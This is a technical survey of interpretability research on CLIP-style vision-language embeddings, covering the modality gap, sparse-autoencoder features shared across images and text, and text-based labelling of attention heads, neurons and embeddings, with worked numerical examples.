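A tool that labels an image "orange, blue, square, triangle" may identify every concept correctly but still mislead a reader about the scene, because the labels don't show which color belongs to which shape. More labels don't help if each describes only one part of the sum. Before claiming that a feature represents "orange square", researchers should check its response to a blue square beside an orange triangle.

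A poor match with a caption does not show that the embedding lacks the information. This also applies to spatial relations. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained their map on captions that differ in spatial terms, accuracy on the What'sUp benchmark rose from 31% to 54%. CLIP's low scores on such tests therefore partly reflect how it compares images with text.

Binding may be easier to find in the patch vectors than in the final embedding. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) reports that probes could tell whether two patches belong to the same object with 82.9% accuracy in CLIP, 10.3 points above the baseline, and 90.2% in a large DINOv2 model. But *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) finds that this signal weakens as the patches get farther apart. At long range, the remaining signal depends on the class of object,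 and the probes are more likely to group separate objects of the same class than objects of different classes. In a picture of a black dog and a brown dog, a probe may therefore group patches from both animals.

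## Why image and text embeddings lie apart, and what that does to text labels

In CLIP's shared space, image embeddings lie in one region and text embeddings in another, so even a perfect caption lands some distance from its image. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, called this separation the modality gap. They also found it in contrastive models of videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences. Its usual measure is the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding,

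$$\text{gap}=\|\bar{\mathbf{x}}-\bar{\mathbf{y}}\|,$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ and $\bar{\mathbf{y}}$ are the two averages, taken after rescaling every embedding to length 1. The largest possible value is 2. Liang and colleagues measured 0.82 for CLIP on 5,000 image-caption pairs from COCO.

They also found that two random images had an average cosine similarity of 0.47, and two random captions 0.51. With a gap of 0.82, these averages imply that an image and a random caption have an average similarity of only about 0.15. The similarity is higher for matching captions, but Lin and colleagues' average for matching web pairs was only 0.34. A photograph therefore tends to be more similar to an unrelated photograph than to its own caption.

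### Why the loss tolerates a gap

Suppose every image embedding has the form $c\,\mathbf{u}+s\,\mathbf{g}$ and every text embedding the form $c\,\mathbf{v}-s\,\mathbf{g}$. The unit vectors $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ hold the content and differ from one image or caption to the next. The unit vector $\mathbf{g}$ is always the same, lies at right angles to every $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, and only marks whether the input was an image or a text. If $c^2+s^2=1$, all embeddings have length 1, and the similarity of an image and a text is

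$$\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}=c^2(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v})-s^2.$$

The term $-s^2$ is the same for every image-text pair, so it doesn't affect CLIP's probabilities or loss. The factor $c^2$ shrinks all differences between similarities, but a lower temperature can compensate for that. In SigLIP, the learned bias can cancel $-s^2$, and the learned scale can compensate for $c^2$.

If the content vectors have the same average for images and texts, the gap equals $2s$. A gap of 0.82 then means that $s$ is 0.41 and $c^2$ is about 0.83, so a temperature of 0.01 has the same effect as 0.012 without a gap. CLIP's temperature ends training at its minimum of 0.01 and can't fall further to offset a wider gap, so widening the gap makes the model's predictions less confident. That raises the loss when the right caption is obvious, but it can lower the loss when the caption is hard to predict.

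Two images have a similarity of $c^2(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{u}')+s^2$, which tends to grow with the gap, but CLIP's loss never compares two images or two texts. In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) added terms that push embeddings of the same modality apart and pull matching pairs together. Both terms penalise $s$ directly. They fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with embeddings of at most 128 dimensions. With CLIP's own loss, the average image and text embeddings stayed 0.66 apart, and a linear classifier could always tell images from texts. With the extra terms, the distance fell to 0.08 and the classifier's accuracy to 73%.

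### Where the gap comes from

Liang and colleagues found that the gap between image and text embeddings exists before training, because an untrained network confines its outputs to a narrow cone. In a randomly initialised ResNet, the average similarity between two embeddings was 0.99, and a cone appeared even when the input was random noise. The non-linear functions between layers are largely responsible. ReLU, for example, sets negative entries to zero, so its outputs share a common component, and the next layer's random weights determine the direction of that component. Initialising the same network 25 times produced 25 distinct cones. Two encoders therefore start with their embeddings in different cones, and on this account, contrastive training keeps them apart at a distance that depends on the temperature.

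Fahim and colleagues removed the gap that exists before training. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder, gave both encoders the same 2,048 images, and shifted the second encoder's outputs to overlap with the first's. After 1,200 epochs the loss was zero, the two encoders' average embeddings were 0.06 apart, and a linear classifier could tell with 100% accuracy which encoder an embedding came from. They conclude that the contrastive loss itself creates the gap. But their gap is less than a tenth of CLIP's, and in 512 dimensions a small but consistent difference is enough for perfect classification.

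Schrodi and colleagues repeated the experiment with identical starting weights and got a gap of 0.058. When the second encoder received a random crop of the image half the time, the gap grew to 0.265. The crop leaves out part of the image, as a caption does, which supports information imbalance as the larger cause. In their experiments with handwritten digits, the gap shrank as captions named more of the image's properties. With complete captions, training closed even a large initial gap, which a cone that persists from initialisation can't explain.

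The effect also appears with real captions. Schrodi and colleagues trained three CLIP models on about 9 million image-text pairs from Conceptual 12M, using full captions for one, a random half of each caption for another, and a random quarter for the third. The gap was smaller in models trained on more of each caption. Models trained on filtered web data also had smaller gaps than models trained on the unfiltered data, at all four dataset sizes compared.

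Schrodi and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The first is that unpredictable captions limit how close matching pairs can get, so training lowers the loss by pushing mismatched pairs apart, which also separates images from texts. The formula for $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}$ counts against this, because moving all images equally far from all texts doesn't lower the loss. The second explanation fits the formula better. When captions are unpredictable, less confident predictions lower the loss, and a wider gap reduces confidence just as a higher temperature does.

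To test the second explanation, the researchers trained a model on full captions and then fine-tuned it on quarter captions. In one version the temperature could still change, and in the other they froze it at about 0.0125. The predictions became about equally uncertain in both, but the gap grew much more when the temperature was frozen. The researchers don't claim that the gap causes the uncertainty, since it may only accompany other changes in the embeddings.

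They also constructed a tiny example with two images and two texts on a circle, in which a third of the pairings are wrong. In the best arrangement their search found, the average image and the average text point in opposite directions. But a gap isn't needed to minimize the loss here. The loss is lowest when the model gives each image's usual text a probability of 2/3. At a temperature of 1, this requires each image's similarity to its usual text to exceed its similarity to the other text by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Their arrangement meets this condition, but so does one in which each image coincides with its usual text and the two pairs are 72° apart.

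With no wrong pairings, a larger lead always lowers the loss, and the largest possible lead requires each image embedding to coincide with its text embedding. Uncertainty therefore allows a gap but doesn't require one. The encoders' starting positions may affect how large the gap becomes, but they can't fully explain it, since the gap of 0.265 arose between encoders that started with none.

### A few coordinates and a failed repair

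Schrodi and colleagues also tested whether the gap hurts performance. Across 98 pretrained models, those with larger gaps did, if anything, slightly better at retrieval and classification. Model size, embedding size and dataset size predicted performance more strongly, so they may explain this pattern. Among models trained on the same dataset, a smaller gap was associated with better results in seven of ten comparisons, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant. The evidence that the gap lowers accuracy is therefore weak.

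These seven results use a relative measure of the gap. It is the average distance between an image and its caption, divided by the sum of that distance and the average distance between two embeddings of the same modality. A value of 0.5 means the two average distances are equal.

Most coordinates of CLIP's embeddings have nearly the same average for images and texts, but a few have very different averages. Two of these are enough to separate COCO's images from its captions perfectly. They may be related to the outlier features that Crabbé and colleagues found in CLIP's image encoders.

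Schrodi and colleagues set the coordinates to zero one after another, starting with the largest difference between image and text embeddings, and rescaled the embeddings each time. The gap gradually closed, but performance fell sharply and recovered only in part. The largest coordinates make up much of an embedding's length, so removing them can change which text is nearest to an image. In an invented example with four coordinates, the right text has a similarity of 0.995 to the image and a wrong one has 0.975. Without the first coordinate, the similarities are 0.822 and 0.917, so the wrong text is nearer.

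Schrodi and colleagues suggest that such simple repairs fail partly because images and texts have different neighbours. For each category, they ranked the other categories by similarity, once with image embeddings and once with text embeddings, and counted how many pairs of categories came in opposite orders. For CLIP, 34% of pairs were reversed on a set of ten categories and about 50% on sets of 100. Two random orders would also give 50%. CLIP can still be accurate at zero-shot classification because that only needs the right text to be nearest, whereas the count gives the order of distant, unrelated categories as much weight as that of close neighbours.

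### Features that are active in only one modality

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, looked for the gap in learned directions instead of coordinates. They trained sparse autoencoders on image and text embeddings together. Their starting point is the Iso-Energy Assumption, which holds that a concept common to both modalities should have the same average squared activation in images as in texts:

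$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}\left[z_k^2\right]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}\left[z_k^2\right],$$

where $z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$. To favour such features, they added a small term to the autoencoder's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}-\frac{\beta}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\mathbf{z}^{\text{img}}_i\cdot\mathbf{z}^{\text{txt}}_i.$$

Here $b$ is the batch size, $\beta$ is about 0.0001, and $\mathbf{z}_i^{\text{img}}$ and $\mathbf{z}_i^{\text{txt}}$ are the feature activations for an image and its caption, rescaled to length 1. The added term is stricter than the assumption because it rewards only features that are active in both an image and its own caption. A feature that responded to dogs in images and to cars in texts could still have equal averages over images and texts, but the term would not reward it.

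The autoencoder uses matching pursuit. It picks the direction that best fits the embedding, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder for a total of 20 steps.

The first test of the method used synthetic embeddings with known features. When shared concepts had the same direction in both modalities, an ordinary autoencoder matched the true pattern of activations with an accuracy of 0.29, and the aligned one with 0.52. When the directions differed, both scored about 0.82. The added term therefore improved accuracy when its assumption of shared directions held, and did not reduce it otherwise. Even at 0.52, though, much of the pattern was not recovered.

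They then trained both kinds of autoencoder on a million LAION image-caption pairs for each of six models: two sizes of CLIP, two sizes of OpenCLIP, SigLIP, and SigLIP 2. The gap was wider in SigLIP (0.97) and SigLIP 2 (1.08) than in CLIP ViT-B/32 (0.72). The aligned autoencoders reconstructed the embeddings almost as well as the ordinary ones, and their shared features accounted for more of the agreement between images and captions. This increase was more than tenfold only in CLIP ViT-B/32 and between about 1.6-fold and 4-fold in the other five models, though the paper describes it as more than an order of magnitude.

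Most features were active in both modalities, but the strongest were active in only one. Within each modality, these strong features pointed in nearly the same direction and were never active together. About nine in ten captions activated one of the strong text-only features. The strong features act as a nearly constant vector that marks the modality, like $\mathbf{g}$ in the formula above. Weaker single-modality features track things such as badly cropped images or lists of names in captions.

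Dhimoïla and colleagues claim that single-modality features fully explain the gap and that removing them does no harm. The table compares ways of closing the gap in CLIP. The last column shows how accurately captions can be told from images by their distance to the tenth-nearest image, where 0.5 is chance.

| Embeddings | Distance between averages | Accuracy of linear classifier | Relative gap | Accuracy from distance to images |
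|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Each modality's average subtracted | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Schrodi and colleagues' coordinates removed | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| Single-modality features removed | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

Subtracting each modality's average embedding brings the usual measure of the gap to zero, but caption embeddings are still easy to tell from image embeddings. Removing the single-modality features mixes the two much more thoroughly. However, the relative gap falls only to 0.41, which means that an image is still about 70% as far from its caption as two embeddings of the same modality typically are from each other. The single-modality features therefore explain most of the separation between the image and text regions, but much less of the distance between an image and its own caption.

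The results only partly support the claim that the removal is harmless. On LAION, the share of items whose partner ranked first fell from 88.2% to 76.0% for CLIP ViT-B/32 but stayed at 96.4% for the larger OpenCLIP model. On COCO, this share fell for all six models, by 5.2 points on average, while zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose by an average of 0.7 points. These comparisons all start from the autoencoder's reconstructions, which had already lost information. With reconstructed embeddings, ViT-B/32 reached only 35.0% on ImageNet, against the 56.7% that Materzyńska and colleagues measured for CLIP's original 512-dimensional embeddings. Subtracting each modality's mean slightly improved the average result on all three datasets.

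Even so, this removal did much less damage than Schrodi and colleagues' attempt. A coordinate that separates the modalities can also hold part of many shared concepts, so setting it to zero deletes that part too. The autoencoder's directions need not follow the coordinates, so they can isolate what is specific to one modality more precisely. If the image-only and text-only directions are at right angles to each other and to the shared ones, deleting them doesn't change the dot product $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}$ between any image and text. After Schrodi and colleagues removed their coordinates, a linear classifier could still separate images from texts perfectly, so those coordinates don't isolate the modality in this way.

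### Whether an image feature and its word share a direction

Sharing features across modalities makes most sense if a concept has the same direction in both. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2025), Papadimitriou and colleagues trained one autoencoder on both modalities and found that the same concept often activated different features in images and in texts, which casts doubt on that assumption. According to Dhimoïla and colleagues, pairs of single-modality features carried much of the information linking images to captions in that work, whereas shared features carried it in their own aligned autoencoders.

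Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, argue that this split comes from the embeddings themselves. They trained separate autoencoders on image and text embeddings from four models, including CLIP and SigLIP 2, and matched image features with text features that tended to be active for the same image-caption pairs. Even in the most strongly correlated matches, the two features usually pointed in different directions. For 65 object categories labelled by people in COCO, the average cosine similarity between the image feature and the text feature was 0.49, or an angle of about 61°.

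Two autoencoders can find different directions just because their training runs differ, so Lee and colleagues also compared autoencoders trained on the same modality. The features of those autoencoders were closer to each other than image features were to text features. Schrodi and colleagues got a similar result by another method. They computed Trager and colleagues' ideal words from both image and text embeddings. The average similarity between the two versions of a concept was about 0.39 for CLIP and 0.45 for SigLIP. The similarity between random directions in 512 dimensions rarely exceeds 0.1, so the two versions are clearly related but far from identical.

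Part of the difference may arise because images contain details that captions seldom mention. For example, a feature for elephants in photographs could include grey skin and dry grass. Lee and colleagues' theory assumes that an image and its caption contain exactly the same concepts at the same strengths, which is unrealistic given this information imbalance. Their measurements of directions don't depend on that assumption.

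If a concept's image and text directions have a similarity of 0.49, the image direction is about $0.86\,\mathbf{w}+0.51\,\mathbf{n}$ and the text direction is about $0.86\,\mathbf{w}-0.51\,\mathbf{n}$, where $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{n}$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The shared part, along $\mathbf{w}$, accounts for about 74% of each direction's squared length. An autoencoder can learn two separate features for the concept, or one feature along $\mathbf{w}$ with other features making up the rest. This would explain why one method finds mostly shared features and another finds separate image and text features in similar embeddings.

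Lee and colleagues prove that the alignment term can worsen reconstruction in a simplified autoencoder with a single concept. If the term's weight is high enough to merge the two directions, the reconstruction loses a share $(1-\rho)/2$ of the concept's squared activation, where $\rho$ is the similarity between the directions. At a similarity of 0.49, the loss is about a quarter. They recommend training separate autoencoders and matching the features afterwards.

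In their test with CLIP embeddings, feature activations from matched autoencoders ranked the right COCO caption first for 16.0% of images. A single autoencoder for both modalities reached 6.1%, or 4.7% with the Iso-Energy term, though the 4.7% figure varied a lot between runs. The test doesn't directly contradict Dhimoïla and colleagues, because they compared reconstructed embeddings instead of activations and used a different type of autoencoder.

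A feature that is active in both modalities may also mean different things in each. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) studied this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that processes image patches and words in the same layers. Other models described the image regions and the words that activated each feature, and judged whether the two descriptions agreed. With an ordinary autoencoder, they agreed for only 29% to 33% of the features that had descriptions in both modalities. One feature from the paper's own autoencoder responded to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text.

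Their autoencoder groups neighbouring patches that attend to one another and encourages each feature to respond to one such group. This raised the agreement to between 32% and 37%. But it left fewer features with descriptions in both modalities, so the share of all describable features with matching descriptions fell in three of the four layers tested. These numbers can't be applied to CLIP, because it has separate encoders and a contrastive loss, but the pug example shows why a feature that is active in both modalities doesn't necessarily represent the same concept in each.

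### The nearest text is not always the right name

The constant part of the gap doesn't change how texts rank by similarity to an image feature, because the vector $\mathbf{g}$ contributes the same amount to the dot product with every text. It does change the absolute similarity, which makes a fixed threshold such as 0.3 hard to interpret. It also causes problems when someone adds a text direction to an image embedding. Dhimoïla and colleagues edited CLIP embeddings of clothing photographs by adding the embedding of a requested change, and the results were distinguishable from real image embeddings 97% of the time. Adding only the shared features of the requested change reduced this to 77% and hardly affected which photographs the edited embeddings retrieved.

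Differences in direction between an image feature and its word matter more for naming. Let $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ be the image feature and $\boldsymbol{\psi}$ the direction of its correct word, with a similarity of 0.49. Then

$$\boldsymbol{\phi}=0.49\,\boldsymbol{\psi}+0.87\,\mathbf{m},$$

where $\mathbf{m}$ is a unit vector at right angles to $\boldsymbol{\psi}$. If $\mathbf{m}$ is unrelated to any word, the correct word still wins, because a word at an angle $\theta$ from it has a similarity of only $0.49\cos\theta$ to the feature. But suppose another word lies 30° from the correct one. It becomes the nearest text if the direction in which it departs from the correct word has a similarity of more than 0.15 to $\mathbf{m}$. For a word 60° away, the threshold is 0.32.

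A random $\mathbf{m}$ would seldom reach even the lower threshold, but $\mathbf{m}$ is unlikely to be random. It may represent an object's usual background, or lettering that often appears with the object, so a feature for elephants could end up nearest to "safari".

Some image features have no correct label among the candidates, or none that captions use. A feature for badly cropped photographs, for example, still gets a label, because every direction has a nearest text. The similarity score alone may not show that the label is wrong, since even correct labels can have modest scores. Testing the label on new images is more reliable, especially on images that contain the usual background without the named object.

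## Describing the encoder's parts with its own text embeddings

Each attention head in CLIP's vision transformer adds a vector to the final image embedding, which lies in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings. A researcher can therefore label a head by comparing its vector with the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo taken in Paris", without first looking through thousands of images. Image and text directions for the same concept differ, though, so these labels need checking.

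### Splitting the embedding by layer, head and patch

The embedding is a sum of what the attention and MLP blocks add to the class token. Gandelsman and colleagues split the attention part further. From token $i$, head $h$ in layer $l$ contributes

$$\mathbf{c}_{i,l,h}=\alpha_i^{l,h}\,P\,W^{l,h}\,\mathbf{z}_i^{l-1},$$

where $\mathbf{z}_i^{l-1}$ is the token's vector before the layer, $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention the class token pays to it, $W^{l,h}$ is the head's own matrix and $P$ maps the result into the shared space. ViT-L/14 has 24 layers of 16 heads and 257 tokens, so the attention part of one embedding splits into 98,688 vectors. Adding up all the vectors from one head gives the head's contribution. Adding up all those from one patch gives the patch's.

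Mean-ablation tests which terms matter by replacing a term with its average over many images. This removes the term's information about a particular image but keeps its constant part. Replacing all the MLP terms in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet only from 75.25% to 74.12%. The loss was 3.2 points in ViT-B/16 and 1.7 in ViT-H/14. Replacing every attention layer except the last four also made little difference, but replacing those four as well reduced accuracy drastically.

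The other layers may still do a lot, because the sum includes only each block's direct contribution. If an MLP in layer 15 detects wheels and a head in layer 22 copies the result to the class token, the result appears in the sum as the head's contribution.

### Choosing phrases for a head

TextSpan, the labelling algorithm from the same paper, starts with a head's contributions to many images and a large pool of candidate phrases. It picks the phrase whose embedding direction accounts for the most variance in the contributions. It then removes that direction from the contributions and from the remaining phrases' embeddings, and repeats.

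Suppose a head's contributions for four images, after subtracting their average, are (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The pool has three phrases, with embeddings (1, 0) for "a red photo", (0.8, 0.6) for "a crimson photo" and (0, 1) for "a striped photo". The table gives the variance of the contributions along each embedding.

| Phrase | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| "a red photo" | 4.50 | chosen already |
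| "a crimson photo" | 3.06 | 0.18 |
| "a striped photo" | 0.50 | 0.50 |

TextSpan picks "red" first. The removal step then leaves only the part of "crimson" that differs from "red", so TextSpan picks "striped" next. Without that step, it would pick "crimson", which adds little to "red".

Variance squares each deviation, so the image at (−3, 0) counts as much towards the label "red" as the image at (3, 0). A head can receive that label because some images push its output away from "red".

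Gandelsman and colleagues labelled the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14 with a pool of 3,498 phrases written by ChatGPT. They then replaced each head's contribution with its projection onto 60 chosen phrases, and every other term with its average. Accuracy fell slightly, from 75.25% to 72.77%. This supports the labels less than it seems to, because the model divides the 1,024 entries of a token vector among 16 heads. Each head's output can therefore vary in at most 64 directions, and 60 phrases cover nearly all of them. The comparison between pools is better evidence, since ChatGPT's descriptions preserved more accuracy than common English words or random vectors at every number of phrases tested.

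### Heads with a theme and heads without one

The table shows the five top phrases, shortened, for six heads. The roles of the first four are the researchers' own.

| Head | Top phrases | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, head 11 | Arizona desert, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus, Seoul | Geographic location |
| Layer 22, head 1 | Semicircular arch, isosceles triangle, oval, rectangular object, sphere | Shape |
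| Layer 22, head 8 | The letters V, F, D, T and X | Letters |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Six subjects, four people, the numbers 3, 10 and fifteen | Counting |
| Layer 21, head 6 | Italian pizzerias, motorsport race, street fashion, animal trainer, countryside sunrise | Unclear |
| Layer 20, head 5 | Samoa, urban nostalgia, the letter K, Colorado Rockies, serendipitous discovery | Unclear |

Even a consistent list of descriptions can leave a head's role unclear. The "counting" head might respond to the number of objects, to written numerals or to both, and finding out which would require images that vary the two separately.

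Gandelsman and colleagues give three possible reasons for mixed lists. The head may have no coherent role, the pool may lack the right phrase, or several heads may have a role only in combination. A head could also hold several concepts at once. TextSpan can't distinguish these cases, because it always returns the best phrases in the pool. If a head responds to sand and the pool contains "Namib Desert" but not "sand", the head will seem to detect places. The researchers also added ChatGPT-generated examples of patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters, to the pool, which makes those patterns easier to find.

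Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, automated the next step. ChatGPT proposed one concept for a head's five phrases, and three language models judged whether each phrase fitted it. The head's consistency score is the number of phrases that all three accepted. One head had almost the same phrases as layer 21, head 6 in the table. ChatGPT labelled it "Professions", although only one phrase, "animal trainer", is about a profession. The consistency score identifies such poor labels, since this head scored at most one out of five.

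Splitting the sum by patch provides another check. For the phrase "Photo taken in Paris, France", one location head's largest contributions came from the patches showing the Eiffel Tower. Maps of these patch contributions, summed over all heads, correctly labeled 75.2% of pixels as object or background, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method tested. However, by the last layers a patch's vector also contains information from other patches, so a bright spot on the map may reflect evidence from elsewhere in the image.

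### Removing heads to test their labels

A phrase can describe most of the variation in a head's output without describing the part that affects CLIP's answers. When CLIP chooses between two captions with embeddings $\mathbf{y}_a$ and $\mathbf{y}_b$, a head with contribution $\mathbf{c}$ affects the choice only through $\mathbf{c}\cdot(\mathbf{y}_a-\mathbf{y}_b)$. Variation orthogonal to that difference, however large, has no direct effect on the choice. Researchers can test a phrase by removing the head and checking whether CLIP's answers change and whether the resulting errors involve what the phrase describes.

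Gandelsman and colleagues did this with Waterbirds, a set of images in which cut-out photographs of water birds and land birds appear on backgrounds of water or land. CLIP often classifies the bird by its background. They mean-ablated the heads they had labelled as location heads and measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. As a control, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times, and kept the best result.

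| Model | Location heads removed | Random heads removed | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 57.5 | 52.3 | 45.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 72.9 | 57.7 | 47.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | 43.3 | 37.0 | 37.2 |

In ViT-L/14, the best random removal of heads produced 10 of the 25 points gained, so not all of the improvement comes from choosing the right heads. The results for each group support the heads' labels better than the total gain does. Accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9% for land birds on water and from 66.2% to 77.8% for water birds on land, the two groups with a misleading background, and changed by at most one point for the other two. In ViT-H/14 the gain was small, and accuracy for water birds on water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%, as expected if the background had been helping the model classify them.

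Madasu and colleagues tested heads on a larger scale by setting their attention weights to zero in six CLIP models. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, removing the consistent heads, whose five phrases all fitted one concept, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of 100 everyday categories, from 68.2% to 51.7%. Removing the inconsistent heads, which had at most one fitting phrase, lowered it only to 65.4%. Removing the consistent heads also lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random heads. There were exceptions, such as a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION, where removing the inconsistent heads lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than removing the consistent ones. The results show that heads with a clear theme tend to be important, but they don't confirm any particular theme, because each test removed heads for many concepts at once.

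A label describes a head's output but not whether that output helps performance, and some heads make performance worse. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports that removing a single head from CLIP can raise average recall in image-text retrieval by up to 1.2%, and that removing all such heads together raises it further.

Liu and colleagues ran a more specific test on the heads that respond to written text. Suppressing these heads raised accuracy under typographic attack by up to 46.9%, while ordinary accuracy fell by about 1% at most. The researchers chose the heads without using text embeddings, so the result supports the idea of specialised heads more than it supports TextSpan.

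### Following neurons through later heads

Labelling heads leaves out the MLP neurons, which are far more numerous and have almost no direct effect on the embedding. Removing a neuron from the running network is not very informative either, because other neurons often encode the same concept and make up for the loss. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, therefore followed each neuron's output through the later attention heads to the embedding. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$ and image $I$, this second-order effect is

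$$\phi_n^l(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\left(p_i^{l,n}\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\right)\left(P\,W^{l',h}\,\mathbf{w}^{l,n}\right).$$

Here $p_i^{l,n}$ is the neuron's activation at token $i$, and $\mathbf{w}^{l,n}$ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream when active. Only the first bracket depends on the image.

Mean-ablating these effects for all neurons in layer 9 of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. Replacing the neurons' activations themselves reduced it only to 52.3%, because the later layers partly compensated. The MLPs therefore matter a great deal, even though their direct effects are negligible.

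Each neuron also matters for only a small share of images, less than 2% by the researchers' estimate. On most images, replacing a neuron's effect with its average lowered accuracy little, but doing so on the 100 images where the effect was largest lowered accuracy significantly.

Every later attention head could send a neuron's output in a different direction, but using a single direction per neuron kept almost all of the classification accuracy. In layer 9, that direction explained only 48.2% of the variance in a neuron's effect. Accuracy can evidently stay high even when much of this variance is lost, and a label for the direction may describe only half of what the neuron does.

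To label the direction, Gandelsman and colleagues wrote it as a weighted sum of text embeddings, using a method related to matching pursuit. With 128 texts per neuron, accuracy came close to the original. One neuron's top words included "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet", and the images that activated it most included both cars and boats. The images are better evidence of polysemanticity than the words, since a list of 128 texts would look mixed for almost any direction. Limousines and yachts are also both associated with luxury, which the model could well have learned from captions.

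The neurons' descriptions predicted some of CLIP's mistakes. The researchers picked two categories, such as dog and deer, and found the neurons that contribute most to telling them apart. They took words from those neurons' descriptions that pointed to the wrong category, then used a language model and an image generator to produce pictures of the right category that also contained the things those words named. On average, CLIP classified 22.7 of every 100 such dog pictures as deer. The figure was 0.3 with words from random neurons and 3.3 with words chosen because their embeddings favoured the wrong category. For four other pairs of categories, CLIP misclassified only 5 to 8 pictures in 100, though this was still more than with the alternative methods. Most descriptions therefore name something that has a real but weak influence on CLIP's classifications.

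A neuron can also change where later heads direct their attention and affect other neurons, but $\phi_n^l$ does not include these effects.

CLIP's ResNets apply ReLU after each addition, so their embedding isn't a plain sum over layers. Bu and Gandelsman therefore decomposed only the final attention pooling layer, into one contribution per neuron-head pair. A fixed set of one fifth of the pairs was enough to keep accuracy within about 5% of the original.

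In one of their examples, a neuron's strongest images clearly show internet routers, but the words with the largest weights in its text description are "kobe", "alfa" and "redmond". When the neuron is paired with one head, the top word is "routers". Combining the heads can therefore produce a misleading label.

### Naming parts of encoders trained without text

Encoders such as DINO have no text encoder to supply labels. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, borrowed CLIP's. They first split an encoder's output into the contributions $\mathbf{c}_i$ of its heads and MLPs. They then trained a linear map $f_i$ for each part, so that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's embedding $\mathbf{x}$ of the same image, by minimising

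$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-\cos\left(\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{c}_i),\,\mathbf{x}\right)\right]+\lambda\sum_i\left\|f_i^{\top}f_i-\mathbb{I}\right\|.$$

The second term keeps each map close to a rotation. Without this term, a map could enlarge a minor feature of a part until it looked like the part's main role.

Labels found through CLIP can be checked on DeiT, a transformer trained to classify ImageNet, because its classifier already has a vector for every category. TextSpan can use these vectors to label DeiT's parts with category names directly. On average, only 18.5% of the ten names found through CLIP matched the ten found directly. Chance would give about 1%, and a single map shared by all parts gave 8%. Near-synonyms counted as misses, but the labels found through CLIP are still much less reliable than CLIP's labels for its own heads.

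Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that a single part often encodes several properties and that several parts often encode the same property, so they scored every combination of part and property instead of giving each part a fixed label. Mean-ablating the ten parts that scored highest for location, but not for birds, raised worst-group accuracy on their version of Waterbirds in all six encoders tested. Accuracy rose from 50.7% to 74.4% in CLIP and from 80.0% to 91.1% in DINO.

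An encoder can therefore develop specialised parts without training on captions. In one example, the parts of an encoder that scored highest for pattern matched a leopard-print handbag with leopards, while those that scored highest for fabric matched it with other glossy bags. The map to CLIP helped to select these parts, but it couldn't have created the similarities, because the comparison used the encoder's own vectors. The last layers can also be important without caption training. Removing the last few layers' contributions quickly destroyed accuracy in DINOv2 as well as in CLIP, whereas encoders trained on ImageNet lost it gradually.

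### Writing an embedding as a short list of words

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) describes the finished embedding of a single image rather than parts of the network. It approximates that embedding with a weighted sum of the embeddings of a few words and phrases, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases common in LAION captions. This builds on the finding that CLIP's embeddings are roughly sums of concept vectors. When the researchers placed two ImageNet photographs on one blank image, the joint embedding was close to 0.48 times one photograph's embedding plus 0.45 times the other's, with a cosine similarity of 0.76.

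The modality gap would prevent such a sum from reaching the image region. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image embedding from the image and the average vocabulary embedding from each word, and rescales the results to length 1. If $\mathbf{z}$ is the adjusted image embedding and the columns of $C$ are the adjusted word embeddings, the weights $\mathbf{w}$ minimise

$$\|C\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{z}\|_2^2+2\lambda\|\mathbf{w}\|_1,\qquad \mathbf{w}\geq 0.$$

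The penalty on the sum of the weights sets most of them to zero, usually leaving 5 to 20 words. The weights cannot be negative because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. A negative weight can't be read as the word's antonym either, since CLIP's embeddings of antonyms are similar (0.72 on average before centring) rather than opposite.

The same method applied to the average image embedding gives "closeup", "flickr" and "posed", so centring mostly removes the information that the input is a photograph.

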